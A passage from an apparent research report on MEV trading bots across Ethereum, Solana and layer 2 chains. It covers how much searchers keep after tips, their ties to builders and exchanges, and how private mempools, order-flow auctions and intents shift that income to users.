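The first group traded rarely but kept about three quarters of its revenue, which suggests that it had few rivals for those trades. The high-volume contracts kept a much smaller share of their revenue but made five times as much money in total. Some of the difference in share arises because Sarenche and Liu selected the first group by its profit per trade.

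Two cases on Solana show how much a searcher can keep when competition is weak. In the WIF backrun of January 2024, the searcher gained 18,333 SOL and tipped 890 SOL, less than 5%. A sandwich program made $13.43 million in a month, probably helped by access to private order flow. It tipped 26% of its takings if that figure already excludes tips, or 34% if it doesn't. Helius links the program to DeezNode, which runs a private mempool.

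A bot can lose its advantage once rivals notice it. Every successful trade is public, and so is the compiled code of the contract that made it. *Light into Darkness* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) found that 334 of 2,052 Ethereum bots (16%) had scrambled their code to make it harder to copy or attack. Three quarters of the bots kept their trading logic off the chain and used the contract only to carry out instructions.

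### From fee wars to paid fast lanes

Bots on Ethereum originally competed in the public mempool. Each bot offered a gas price, watched its rivals' offers and raised its own until the next block arrived. Losing transactions often still got into the block, where they failed and cost their senders gas. Mancino and Sevim write that this bidding filled blocks with failed transactions and raised fees for ordinary users. Some bots deliberately filled blocks to delay their competitors.

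Private bundles largely ended this on Ethereum, because a losing bundle never reaches the chain and the bot pays nothing for it. Pahari and colleagues found that only 1.2% of successful arbitrages and liquidations between September 2023 and July 2025 went through the public mempool. Public submissions still accounted for about 87% of the bots' failed transactions.

Arbitrum used to process transactions in order of arrival, so bots competed to reach the sequencer first. A higher fee didn't buy a better position. In April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which sells a fast lane for one minute at a time. Bots submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. For that minute, everyone else's transactions wait an extra 200 milliseconds.

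Timeboost was supposed to turn the money spent on speed into income for Arbitrum, but few bidders take part. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025), whose data run to April 2026, covers 494,000 auctions and 48.5 million fast-lane transactions. Three entities won 99.74% of the auctions, and they used the lane mainly for CEX-DEX arbitrage. About 30% of the fast-lane transactions failed.

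Competition in the auction also declined over time. Resale services began selling access to the fast lane by the transaction, so a searcher no longer had to bid for a whole minute. With fewer serious bidders, the second-highest bid fell, which reduced Arbitrum's revenue and made the lane cheaper for the few who still bid.

On Solana, bots compete through both payments and network access. They bid in Jito's auctions and can also pay the network's priority fee. According to Helius, they also run their own nodes or work with validators that have a lot of SOL staked to get more current information. Solana also favors transactions that arrive through such validators. Before May 2024, transaction order depended more on luck, so bots sent many copies of the same trade. A software update that month made the order depend more predictably on fees.

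Base now divides its two-second blocks into shorter rounds called Flashblocks. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (2026) predicts that the winning fee in these rounds will be well below a trade's value when few searchers compete and will approach that value as more join. Shorter rounds also leave less time for price gaps to open. The paper cites research that found that pools' arbitrage losses, which are the arbitrage bots' income, were 20% to 70% lower when the time between blocks fell from 12 seconds to a tenth of a second.

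### How much do builders and validators take?

The libMEV data for September 2024 to August 2025 give the best breakdown by strategy. Adadurov and colleagues report the average share that searchers tipped per trade and the total tips in dollars. The last two columns are calculated from those totals.

| Strategy on Ethereum | Extracted ($ million) | Tips ($ million) | Average share tipped per trade | Share of all dollars tipped | Left for searchers ($ million) |
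|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attacks | 66.5 | 57.8 | 95% | 87% | 8.7 |
| Arbitrage not aimed at a particular trade | 52.6 | 18.3 | 67% | 35% | 34.3 |
| Backruns | 28.2 | 18.3 | 76% | 65% | 9.9 |
| Liquidations | 21.2 | 7.0 | 68% | 33% | 14.2 |
| **All** | **168.5** | **101.3** | **79%** | **60%** | **67.2** |

Sandwich attacks brought in the most money but left searchers with the least. Because many bots can see a public trade and calculate the best attack, searchers bid against each other and tipped away 90% to 95% of the money, whether the attack was large or small.

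Bots tipped about 45% on the smallest arbitrages and about 75% on the largest, so tips should make up a larger share of all arbitrage dollars than the 67% average across trades, but they make up only 35%. A few very large trades with tiny tips must have lowered that share. Some of these trades may have been real windfalls that nobody else noticed. Others may be pricing errors like those that inflated EigenPhi's sandwich profits, in which case searchers kept less than $34.3 million.

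Competition for sandwich attacks on public trades hasn't eased. In early 2023, jaredfromsubway.eth spent about 85% of its revenue on gas. In spring 2026, all sandwich bots on Ethereum together paid out about 97%, according to the corrected EigenPhi figures. Competition has eased among the few bots that attack private trades, and the two still active in 2026 gave up only about a third of their gross profit.

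The share of revenue that arbitrage bots on Ethereum pay out shows no clear trend. They paid out 77% in gas and tips in 2023, according to the data that Sarenche and Liu used. The libMEV figures imply that they tipped 45% in the year to August 2025, counting backruns as arbitrage. In Bitquery's 30-day sample from 2026, they paid out 59%. Differences in method could account for much of the variation.

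Wu and colleagues found that the trading firms SCP and Wintermute, as searchers, kept only 10% to 15% of their revenue from CEX-DEX arbitrage, though the rest went to builders they were integrated with.

### Paying for failed attempts on layer 2 chains

Base and Optimism have no service that keeps losing bundles off the chain, so a bot that probes for an arbitrage pays a fee whether it finds one or not. Economists call a contest in which the losers also pay an all-pay auction. Each bidder offers less than it would if only the winner paid, but in theory the bidders together still pay as much as in an ordinary auction. If ten equally good bots compete for $1, their combined fees should come to about $1.

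Solmaz and colleagues found arbitrage trades with a test much like Bitquery's, identified the contracts behind them and excluded those that weren't arbitrage bots. They then examined all of the remaining contracts' transactions, including those that made no trade.

| First quarter of 2025 | Base | Optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage bots' share of all gas | 51% | 55% |
| Gas used by attempts that made no trade | 48% | 52% |
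| Arbitrage bots' share of all fees | 23% | 17% |

The bots paid so little because they offered low gas prices. Other users paid, on average, more than three times as much per unit of gas on Base and at least five times as much on Optimism.

The probing increased sharply after March 2024, when an Ethereum upgrade called Dencun made layer 2 transactions much cheaper and both chains increased their capacity. On Optimism, gas use by everyone else didn't rise consistently afterwards, so the bots took up most of the added capacity. The ten largest arbitrage contracts on Base made a trade in only 0.58% of their transactions, compared with 1.49% on Optimism and 56% on Arbitrum.

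*There Will Be Spam*, by Pahari and colleagues, measures what the failures cost the bots. It looks for transactions whose only effect on the chain was the fee, and found nearly 1.4 billion of them between September 2023 and July 2025. They made up 2.6% of all transactions on Ethereum, 24% on Optimism and 37% on Base. Not all came from MEV bots, since the count also includes ordinary swaps that failed and some phishing attempts.

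Pahari and colleagues then sorted the bots by how they chose the size of their trades. If a bot's instructions to its contract included an exact token amount, it had calculated that trade in advance. They classed a bot as speculative if none of its successful trades included an exact amount, and as mixed if only some did. The profits below are net of fees for both successful and failed transactions.

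| Type of bot | Optimism: bots | Share profitable | Total profit (ETH) | Base: bots | Share profitable | Total profit (ETH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative arbitrage | 2,132 | 13% | −31 | 8,813 | 23% | −28 |
| Calculated arbitrage | 142 | 22% | −12 | 693 | 25% | 74 |
| Mixed arbitrage | 221 | 40% | 107 | 581 | 46% | 1,437 |
| Speculative liquidation | 433 | 62% | 106 | 557 | 71% | 390 |
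| Calculated liquidation | 17 | 59% | 9 | 35 | 69% | 158 |
| Mixed liquidation | 61 | 79% | 398 | 96 | 79% | 778 |

Speculative arbitrage bots on Base completed 8.5 million trades and sent 658 million transactions that changed nothing. Together they lost 28 ETH, or about $84,000 at $3,000 per ETH, which is less than $10 per bot. Their fees almost exactly equaled their income, as the all-pay model predicts for bots with no advantage over one another.

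The paper says speculative MEV is unprofitable on average, but its figures show a loss only for arbitrage. Speculative liquidation bots made a profit on both chains, enough to make speculative bots profitable overall. Liquidations are rarer and need more preparation, which probably keeps many competitors away.

Mixed bots earned the most. The 581 that pursued arbitrage on Base made about 2.5 ETH each, or roughly $7,400 over 23 months, before the cost of servers and labor. Sending many transactions did not make up for choosing them poorly. The five largest speculative arbitrage bots on Optimism sent nearly 45% of the failed arbitrage attempts but made only 14% of the successful trades.

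Some bots reduce their losses by probing only when conditions look promising. *How a MEV bot hunts without a mempool*, a post on the Flashbots forum, examines 1,784 bursts of activity by one bot between April and June 2026. Each failed probe cost a fraction of a cent. Unprofitable bursts lasted a median of five seconds and profitable ones much longer, because the bot kept going after a success and stopped when it found nothing.

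These profit figures are estimates too. For Ethereum, the same paper gives a total of 289,583 ETH, or almost $870 million. That is far more than other studies found, so the total probably includes overvalued tokens or doesn't subtract many of the tips. Similar errors could affect the layer 2 figures, although Pahari and colleagues could read the fees directly from the chain.

### How many bots survive?

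New bots are cheap to launch. Pahari and colleagues counted 10,769 on Base, 2,999 on Optimism and 1,845 on Ethereum over the 23 months. These counts leave out bots that never completed a trade, so the true failure rate must be higher than the table shows.

A bot in these studies is usually a contract, and one owner can have many. Solmaz and colleagues found 50 arbitrage contracts on Base with identical code, possibly deployed by the same person or group. An owner can also replace one contract with another, as the owner of jaredfromsubway.eth did in 2024, so when a contract stops trading, its owner hasn't necessarily quit.

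Luo and colleagues report that many MEV bots on Ethereum are inactive, and assume that their owners abandoned them because profits had fallen. The 2,052 bots they studied made about $40 million in total, or $19,500 each on average. Of this, $11.2 million went to 74 bots that combined arbitrage with sandwich attacks, or about $151,000 each.

The 2023 arbitrage data show a similar divide. The 46 contracts that ranked highest by profit within Sarenche and Liu's three groups, 5% of the total, made about 62% of all the profit. Eleven of these were high-volume contracts that earned an average of about $366,000 each that year. At the other end, 616 contracts earned about $130 each, before the cost of their failed attempts.

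Sarenche and Liu also used a model to show how a cost advantage can give one searcher near-total control when an auction has a single winner. They simulated 20 searchers whose costs used up different shares of each opportunity's value. When four searchers had typical costs of 15% and the rest had costs of 30% or 52%, profits were as concentrated as if about four equal searchers had shared them. In another simulation, one searcher took nearly all the profit when it had costs of 10% and found 98% of the opportunities, while the others had costs of 30% or more and found about half or fewer.

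## What do the most profitable strategies need outside the blockchain?

CEX-DEX arbitrage earns more than any other strategy researchers have measured on Ethereum, but a program can't do it with a blockchain address alone. Half of each trade happens on an exchange such as Binance, which checks its customers' identities. Searchers also need tokens in several places, fast access to prices and, often, an arrangement with a block builder.

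*Where Does MEV Really Come From?* examines trading in one of Uniswap's largest ETH pools in late September 2025. On an average day, identifiable CEX-DEX arbitrage made up about $2.0 million of the $6.4 million traded, while sandwich attacks accounted for about $90,000 and arbitrage between pools for about $45,000. The true figure for CEX-DEX arbitrage may be higher, since a model that allows for sudden price jumps implies about $3.7 million a day.

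### Estimating the hidden half of the trade

Wu and colleagues searched Ethereum's records from August 8, 2023 to March 8, 2025. They counted a transaction as probable CEX-DEX arbitrage if it met these conditions:

- It never appeared in the public mempool.
- It included the first trade in its direction in at least one pool in that block.
- It exchanged one token listed on a major exchange for another.
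- It wasn't part of a sandwich attack, an arbitrage between pools, a liquidation or a backrun from an order-flow auction.
- It didn't go through a contract that ordinary users trade with.

This produced 8.7 million transactions, and 23 searchers accounted for 99% of the volume.

The chain doesn't show what a searcher did on the exchange, so Wu and colleagues estimated it from Binance's prices. Suppose a searcher buys an amount x of token A from a pool and pays with an amount y of token B. If it reverses the trade on the exchange at time t, it makes

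revenue(t) = x × P_A(t) − y × P_B(t) − exchange fees,

where P_A and P_B are the two tokens' dollar prices. Wu and colleagues calculated this for every half second from one second before the start of the slot to ten seconds after it. They divided each result by the size of the trade and took the median across all of a searcher's trades.

For 19 of the 23 searchers, the median held steady or rose to a peak, then fell. A searcher's selling should push the price down, so Wu and colleagues assumed that each searcher reversed its trades at its own peak. SCP's peak came half a second after the start of the slot, and Wintermute's came 1.5 seconds after the start. The other four searchers had no clear peak, probably because they held their tokens for longer, and the profit estimates exclude them.

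### Who made the money?

The 19 searchers made 7.2 million arbitrages and extracted $233.8 million. Wintermute, SCP and Kayle took 73% of that, and their share had risen to about 90% by early 2025. Only 12 of the 19 were still active by October 2024.

The table shows eight of them, six under made-up names. The last column, and the tips and profit in the bottom row, are calculated from Wu and colleagues' figures.

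| Searcher | Main builder | Traded ($ billion) | Extracted ($ million) | Tips ($ million) | Kept ($ million) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | rsync | 74.8 | 71.4 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 34% |
| SCP | Beaverbuild | 63.5 | 71.1 | 57.4 | 13.7 | 19% |
| Kayle | Titan | 41.0 | 28.3 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 43% |
| Galio | None | 25.9 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 55% |
| Shen | None | 12.3 | 18.1 | 6.3 | 11.8 | 65% |
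| Lucian | None | 3.9 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 64% |
| Maokai | None | 0.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 75% |
| Graves | Titan | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.35 | −0.18 | Loss |
| **All 19** | | **241.7** | **233.8** | **143.7** | **90.1** | **39%** |

Wu and colleagues call a searcher neutral if it sent no more than half of its volume to any one builder. Neutral searchers kept a larger share because they paid each builder only enough to get into the block. Some also specialized in small tokens, where price gaps are wider and the largest firms trade less.

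Wintermute and SCP had a reason to tip more. Wintermute was integrated with the builder rsync and SCP with Beaverbuild, so a large tip helped their builder win the block, and whatever the builder didn't pass on to the proposer stayed within the business. In Beaverbuild's blocks, SCP kept $11.1 million as a searcher and Beaverbuild kept $66.7 million. SCP's low margin is therefore a poor measure of what the combined business earned. Graves tipped Titan twice what Graves extracted, which would make sense only if Titan returned some of the money privately.

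The profit estimates are upper bounds for the trades they cover. They assume that every searcher reversed its trades at its best moment, never moved the exchange's price and paid Binance's lowest fee, and they leave out the cost of servers and staff. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I*, cite earlier research by their firm, the investor Greenfield, which assumed that searchers keep roughly 10% on an average trade and up to 30% on the largest. At 10%, the 19 searchers would have kept about $23 million instead of $90 million. Private refunds from builders would raise the true figure, but outsiders can't see them.

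### A verified account and a low fee

Large exchanges verify their customers' identities because anti-money-laundering laws require it. An individual shows an identity document, and a company names its owners and directors. A program can do neither, so it has to trade through a person's or company's account. The account's owner can withdraw the money, and the exchange can freeze it.

The account also needs low fees. Binance (2024) lists a fee of 0.1% for regular customers who trade at the current market price. To get the lowest rate, 0.01725%, a customer must trade $4 billion in 30 days, hold 5,500 BNB (the exchange's own token) and pay the fees in BNB. The volume is hard to fake because Binance can disqualify trades that customers make with themselves or through accounts registered illegally in bulk. According to a Binance announcement from July 2026, the top fee level still depends on volume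 and BNB holdings.

The difference is large enough to determine whether the business is viable. This table uses averages from Wu and colleagues' data and assumes one exchange trade per arbitrage.

| Per $10,000 traded | Lowest Binance fee | Regular Binance fee |
|---|---|---|
| Price gap captured, after gas | $11.40 | $11.40 |
| Exchange fee | −$1.73 | −$10.00 |
| Tip to the builder | −$5.95 | −$5.95 |
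| **Left for the searcher** | **$3.72** | **−$4.55** |

A regular customer would lose money on the average trade, so would have to wait for wider price gaps. Even Wintermute's arbitrage volume averaged about $3.9 billion a month, just under the threshold for the lowest fee. Most of the 19 searchers must therefore have done other business on the exchange or paid higher fees than Wu and colleagues assumed.

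The fee matters much less for small tokens. Maokai extracted about $75 per $10,000 traded, so it could have paid the regular fee and still kept most of its profit.

Fees also vary between exchanges. Binance.US's *Cryptocurrency Trading Fees* lists a fee of 0.02% for all customers on most pairs, almost as low as Binance's best. In April 2026, Binance.US listed entry-level fees of 0.40% at Kraken and 1.20% at Coinbase. A low fee helps only if the exchange has enough buyers to absorb large trades within seconds, and traders must still pass the identity check.

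### Inventory and speed

A searcher that buys ETH from a pool and sells the same amount on Binance a second later must already have ETH there, because a transfer would take minutes. It also needs dollars or other tokens on the chain to pay the pool. Both balances must be large enough to cover its trades. The average arbitrage in Wu and colleagues' data was worth about $33,600, and Wintermute traded around $130 million a day.

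In *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that these requirements favor large trading firms. They identified 322 Ethereum contracts whose trades between September 2023 and August 2025 seemed to have a second half elsewhere, usually on an exchange. Two of the contracts paid 56% of the group's tips. Many small contracts also kept trading, so the need for capital limits a searcher's size more than it prevents entry.

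Prices can move a long way within a slot. On December 9, 2024, ETH jumped from $3,542 to $3,640 on Binance in one second. A searcher that learns of such a move late, or can't update its bid before the builder finishes the block, will lose the trade or win it at the wrong price.

In *Becoming Immutable*, Canidio and Pahari (2025) observed this competition directly, using 15,097 blocks provided by a relay. Builders had submitted these blocks during eight minutes of December 2024, and most never reached the chain. Two CEX-DEX bots, apparently tied to different builders, sent about a third of the transactions and paid an average of 60% of all fees in the blocks where they appeared.

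A bot shouldn't tip more than it expects to earn, so its tip implies the worst exchange price at which the trade would still break even. The two bots' implied prices were almost identical, and they were 0.01% to 0.016% better than Binance's public price at the time. That difference is worth $1.00 to $1.60 on a $10,000 trade, a substantial part of the $3.72 profit in the table. The bots may have used other trading venues or predicted where the price was going. Either way, a newcomer that relied on Binance's public price would often have bid too little.

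### Deals with builders

Some searchers and trading apps send their transactions to only one builder. That builder can then assemble a block its rivals can't match, and it has to bid only slightly more than they do to win. In return, the sender gets secrecy, exact placement in the block and refunds when it has tipped more than necessary (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026, *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II*).

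Nobody publishes these agreements, so researchers infer them from where the tips go. Zhang and colleagues gave every contract an exclusivity score:

score = Σ over weeks [√R × Σ over builders p × ln(p / s)].

R is the amount the contract's transactions paid builders that week, p is the share of R that went to a given builder, and s is that builder's share of all blocks. A contract that pays builders in proportion to their blocks scores zero. A contract that pays 100 ETH a week, all to a builder with half of the blocks, scores about 6.9 a week and would pass the cutoff of 108 after 16 weeks.

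By this measure, 75 contracts had exclusive ties and brought in 71% of what builders earned from trading. Nine of the 75 were in the group of 322 and paid 71% of that group's tips. The measure detects a strong preference for one builder, which may not always reflect a formal deal.

Pahari and Canidio (2025), in *How Exclusive are Ethereum Transactions?*, use the relay data and reach a different result. Transactions that only one builder had were worth 77% to 84% of all fees in the winning blocks, but only 7% to 8.4% of that value came from senders who used a single builder for everything. Zhang and colleagues count a searcher as exclusive if it sends most of its trades to Titan and a few to others, but Pahari and Canidio do not. Their sample covers a very short period and contains few of Beaverbuild's blocks. Together, the two studies suggest that many searchers strongly prefer one builder,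 but fewer use only one.

Such a preference can reduce profits, as a contest between builders showed in 2024. Early that year, Titan reportedly signed a deal with Banana Gun, an app for trading through the messaging service Telegram. Beaverbuild was also gaining valuable order flow, and rsync's share of blocks fell from 25% to below 15%. Wintermute responded by giving rsync more of its arbitrage revenue so that rsync could bid higher. By June, Wintermute's median profit margin had fallen below 10%.

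Kayle then began sending many of its best trades to Titan. By September, rsync built less than 5% of blocks, and Wintermute's margin recovered as it reduced its support for its builder. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between Titan's daily share of blocks and Kayle's volume in those blocks. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a builder that wins more blocks includes more of everyone's trades.

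### Private access on Solana

On Solana, the valuable connection is with validators, because a validator sees incoming transactions as its turn as leader approaches. Helius describes a validator run by DeezNode, which operates a private mempool. The validator held 0.2% of all staked SOL in early 2025, so it would have led only about one slot in 500. A private mempool therefore needs other validators to join.

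This helps explain the offers several validator operators reported, some of which came with documents setting out profit shares and expected earnings. Searchers need an invitation to see the transactions, even if they have money and a good program.

Income from sandwich attacks can also help a validator attract more stake, which gives it more turns as leader. The DeezNode validator's stake grew from 308,000 to 802,500 SOL in less than four weeks in late 2024. About a fifth of its stake came through Marinade, a service where validators bid for deposits. Operators with extra income can bid more.

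### Who leads in 2026?

Wintermute has lost its clear lead in CEX-DEX arbitrage to a newcomer. Rosenmayr and Samadi estimate that Wintermute paid about 70% of the strategy's tips in the first quarter of 2026, while SCP's share fell to about 5%. By midyear, a contract whose address begins with 0xbdb3ba had moved slightly ahead of Wintermute, and the two together paid 83% of the tips. The new contract sometimes combines more than 50 swaps in one transaction, and its owner is unknown.

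Titan is the largest builder, with 50.6% of blocks in a one-day snapshot from Rated's *PBS Landscape*, followed by BuilderNet with 29.9% and Quasar with 15.5%. BuilderNet is a joint project whose operators share order flow inside secure hardware. Beaverbuild was as large as Titan until mid-2025, when it began moving its business to BuilderNet. Coin Metrics' *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* also links Beaverbuild's decline to this partnership.

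Many of Beaverbuild's partners didn't follow it. The Telegram trading app Maestro switched to Titan around February 2026, and jaredfromsubway.eth, which had sent its trades mainly to Beaverbuild, began sending them to all the larger builders. SCP stayed with BuilderNet. Wintermute had already moved to Titan around November 2025, and rsync closed the following month.

Joint ownership of searchers and builders has therefore become less important, while exclusive routing has concentrated around Titan. Five of the seven largest tip payers in May 2026 appeared to use a single builder, and four of those used Titan: Wintermute, 0xbdb3ba, Maestro and Banana Gun. Titan built about half of all blocks but kept 80% to 85% of what builders had left after paying proposers, before any later refunds. Greenfield has invested in Titan's parent company, which is a reason for caution about Rosenmayr and Samadi's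 praise of Titan's service, but the block shares and tips come from public data.

These ties can end quickly. Wintermute, Maestro and jaredfromsubway.eth all changed their routing within about a year, so a newcomer with valuable trades has a chance of finding a partner.

### What can an anonymous program still do?

| Requirement | Main use | Does it need a legal person? | What else does it take? |
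|---|---|---|---|
| Verified exchange account | CEX-DEX arbitrage | Yes | Approval by the exchange |
| Low exchange fee | CEX-DEX arbitrage in major tokens | Yes, because it belongs to an account | Very high volume, or a cheap exchange with enough buyers |
| Inventory in several places | CEX-DEX and cross-chain arbitrage | Only for funds on a centralized exchange | Money |
| Fast servers and price data | Nearly every strategy | Not necessarily | Money and skill |
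| Preferred access to a builder | CEX-DEX arbitrage and sandwich attacks | Apparently not | Valuable trades and mutual trust |
| Private mempool on Solana | Sandwich attacks | Unclear | An invitation and a share of the profit |
| Contract with a trading app | Gives a builder or auction its users' trades | Usually | A business the app is willing to deal with |

The anonymous owner of jaredfromsubway.eth had a close relationship with Beaverbuild, so builders don't always insist on a legal identity. But an anonymous searcher would have trouble suing a builder that copied its trades or withheld a refund, so its main protection is that the builder wants its future business.

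The exchange account is harder to replace. A program could reverse its trade on a DEX on another chain, but that would be cross-chain arbitrage, which took in only about $10 million in the year studied. It could also use someone else's exchange account, but that person would then control the funds.

A program with no legal identity can still do arbitrage between pools, ordinary backruns, liquidations, blind probing and sandwich attacks on public trades. Rosenmayr and Samadi find no dominant searcher in arbitrage between pools, partly because flash loans reduce the advantage of having capital. But the income is irregular, and most of the money from the largest opportunities can still go to the builder. In March 2026, someone using Aave's website swapped $50 million for tokens worth about $35,000. The searcher that won the backrun paid the builder a $34 million tip, more than two thirds of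 the user's loss.

By the annual estimates given earlier, strategies that don't need a centralized exchange account bring in about four fifths of what all searchers keep. Part of that comes from sandwich attacks on Solana, where the most profitable program probably depended on private access.

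## How much of the bots' income is being taken away by new trading systems?

New trading systems have removed most of what sandwich attacks earned on Ethereum, where monthly income from them fell by about three quarters in the year to October 2025. Searchers lost little profit, because they had been paying nearly all of that money to builders and validators. Other systems redirect the tips on backruns and liquidations to users, wallets and lending protocols. Arbitrage has changed less, and sandwich bots on Solana still carry out about 20,000 attacks a day.

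### Private mempools

A trader can use a private mempool by changing one setting in her wallet, the address of the server that receives her transactions. That server sends them directly to builders, so the public first sees her swap when it appears in a block, too late for a sandwich bot to trade ahead of it. Many wallets choose the server for their users.

*When Frontrunning is Alchemy* reports that 85% of trades on Ethereum's DEXs, and 95% of the volume, went through private routes in spring 2026. Rosenmayr and Samadi put the share of volume at 92% in the months before August. These figures include the bots' own trades. If bots account for about half of the volume, as Rosenmayr and Samadi found on Uniswap, and trade only through private routes, then 84% to 90% of everyone else's volume is private.

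The trades that remain public make up 15% of all trades but only 5% of volume, so the average public trade is less than a third the size of the average private one. This helps explain why the bots' income fell so sharply even though, as Coinspeaker reports, the number of attacks stayed high. A drop in speculation in new tokens on Ethereum after early 2024 also contributed to the decline.

Coinspeaker puts the bots' margin at about 5%. Their net profit averaged $260,000 a month, and one attack in January 2025 brought in more than $800,000 of the year's total.

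Sandwich bots began paying more in priority fees again in the weeks before the theft from jaredfromsubway.eth in June 2026. Their share of all priority fees from MEV climbed back to between 35% and 51%, after declining from above 60% in early 2024. Rosenmayr and Samadi suspect a bidding war. A new rival was paying about 20% of all sandwich fees, and in four weeks jaredfromsubway.eth had roughly tripled what it paid per dollar traded. If there was a bidding war, the extra money went to builders and validators, and the bots' margins shrank.

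Many victims switch to private routes after an attack. *Sandwiched and Silent* followed 36,205 traders after their first public sandwich, using data from November 2024 to February 2025. Within 60 days, 37% had sent a transaction privately for the first time. The share was 54% among traders who had suffered seven attacks.

### How well do private routes protect traders?

The same paper found 2,932 private attacks and 117,581 public ones in November and December 2024. By its counts, attackers hit about 3.4% of public swaps and 0.04% of private swaps. This comparison makes private routes look somewhat safer than they are, because many private swaps come from CEX-DEX bots and offer nothing to attack.

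The true number of private attacks was probably lower. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer, and part of the difference came from outages in the public archive, which had made some public trades look private. The 30,607 private attacks they counted on Ethereum over three years made a total profit of $254,566 after fees, or about $85,000 a year.

Private trades can also become visible by accident. Ethereum occasionally discards a block that arrived too late, and anyone who received that block can read its trades before they are included in a later block. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,576 sandwich attacks on such trades and could calculate the profit on 1,178 of them. In about half of these, the trade had also appeared in the public mempool in the meantime, and the bots paid 76% of their gross profit in fees and made a median of one cent per attack. When the trade was visible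 only in the discarded block, they paid 11% in fees and made a median of $37.

Private routing leaves bots fewer trades to attack, but each remaining trade can be worth far more to a bot with information its rivals lack.

### Order-flow auctions

A private route also shuts out backrunners, who do the user no harm. An order-flow auction lets them back in and makes them pay the user. *Private MEV Protection RPCs* (Janicot and Vinyas, 2025) and Heimbach and colleagues describe how MEV Blocker, one such auction, works:

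1. The user's wallet sends a signed swap to MEV Blocker.
2. MEV Blocker removes the signature and shows the swap to searchers, mixed in with fake ones. It hides the slippage tolerance and withholds swaps that are unlikely to offer a backrun.
3. Searchers return bundles with their bids.
4. MEV Blocker discards bundles built around fake swaps, restores the signature on the real one and forwards the bundles to builders.
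5. The winning builder includes the swap, the backrun and a payment to the user.

Without the signature, a searcher can't avoid paying by submitting the swap itself. MEV-Share, run by Flashbots, instead lets users choose which details searchers see. Both auctions reject any bid to trade ahead of the user, no matter how high it is.

MEV-Share gives the user 90% of the eligible MEV by default, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Block Ordering Can Reward Searchers and Cut Swap Output* (2026). If the eligible amount in the $72 backrun described earlier is the searcher's $60 tip, the money divides as follows.

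| | Ordinary bundle | Order-flow auction |
|---|---|---|
| User | $0 | $54 |
| Builder and proposer | $60 | $6 |
| Gas | $2 | $2 |
| Searcher | $10 | $10 |
| **Total** | **$72** | **$72** |

The user's $54 is 0.18% of her $30,000 purchase and covers more than half of the $90 pool fee. The searcher earns the same as before, and the builder and proposer bear the whole cost. The searcher would earn less only if the auction attracted stronger competition. If rivals pushed the winning bid up to $68, the user would get $61.20 and the searcher would keep $2. If nobody bid, the user would get nothing.

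The difference matters most for large mistakes. A 90% rebate on the $34 million backrun tip of March 2026 would have returned $30.6 million to the user.

### Who receives the rebates?

The total is hard to measure because services often pay rebates later and in combined sums, so the blockchain doesn't show which trade earned which payment. Tips on backruns suggest a rough ceiling for the rebates from this strategy. These tips came to $18.3 million on Ethereum in the year to August 2025, so rebates of 90% on all of them would have totaled $16.5 million.

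Order-flow auctions also refund ordinary priority fees, usually 90% of them, and often to the wallet's operator. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that people who swap through the wallet MetaMask pay an average of $1.20 in priority fees, up from about 15 cents in early 2024, and that the refunds generally don't reach them. At 90%, the refund on an average swap would be $1.08. An operator that keeps this money has a reason to suggest higher fees than users need, and most users accept the suggested fee.

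Wallet companies are also gaining control of the auctions. Consensys, which makes MetaMask, has bought MEV Blocker. Blink has absorbed a smaller rival, Merkle.

The auctions can even create new opportunities for bots. Heimbach and colleagues warn that these auction services are spreading to Base, Arbitrum and Robinhood Chain. Previously, only the sequencer could see a pending trade on those chains, but an auction may show it to selected searchers.

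### Intents and batch auctions

With an intent, the user doesn't specify a route through particular pools. She signs a statement of what she will pay and the least she will accept, and competing programs called solvers offer to fulfil it. BlockEden.xyz's *Fighting MEV in 2026* describes the process on CoW Swap:

1. CoW Swap collects orders for about 30 seconds and closes the batch.
2. Each solver proposes which orders to fill, at what prices and from which sources.
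3. The proposal that gives traders the most above their minimums wins.
4. Everyone trading the same pair of tokens in the batch gets the same price.

Solvers first try to match traders with each other. Suppose one person wants to buy ETH with 30,000 USDC and another wants to sell 10 ETH. In the pool from the first example, the buyer would get 9.872 ETH, and the seller, trading separately, would get 29,615 USDC. If a solver matches them at $3,000 per ETH, the buyer gets 10 ETH and the seller gets 30,000 USDC. Each gains about $385 before any service fee. The match doesn't move any pool's price, so bots have no trade to sandwich and no $72 backrun to capture.

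UniswapX and 1inch Fusion typically auction each order separately. The price starts in the user's favor and gradually worsens toward her minimum until a solver finds it profitable and fills the order. For example, a solver might obtain 9.97 ETH from several pools and its own Binance account, then deliver 9.95 ETH to the user for 30,000 USDC. It would keep 0.02 ETH, or about $60, before gas.

An MEV bot might otherwise have earned part of that $60 in trading income. BlockEden.xyz lists market-making firms and former searchers among CoW Swap's solvers. A solver that can trade on Binance has the same advantages as a CEX-DEX searcher. Solvers are also bots, but they compete on the price they offer the user.

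These three services also leave less for builders. Rosenmayr and Samadi, whose firm has invested in CoW Protocol, find that the services spend little on priority fees. But orders that solvers can't match still go through the pools, where they move prices and leave gaps for arbitrage bots as before.

### Auctions run by lending protocols and pools

Liquidators compete to have their transactions placed directly after a price update, and an oracle provider can auction that position. In 2025, Aave began using Chainlink's system, Smart Value Recapture, which offers new prices to liquidators through a private auction. The winning bundle contains the price update followed by the liquidation, and Aave and Chainlink share most of the payment. If no bid succeeds, the ordinary price feed supplies the new price after a short delay, during which the collateral can lose more value.

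If the bot in the earlier liquidation example bid its $150 tip in such an auction, most of it would go to Aave and Chainlink instead of the builder, and the bot would still keep $42.79. Liquidators on Ethereum spent only a third of the money they extracted on tips in the year to August 2025. An auction can recover the other two thirds only if it makes liquidators compete harder, but the most profitable liquidations are often ones few rivals can handle.

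Pools can recover arbitrage profit in a similar way. Uniswap v4 lets a pool's creator attach extra code called hooks. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) notes that hooks can change the fee from trade to trade and return MEV to the pool's depositors. There are several ways to do this:

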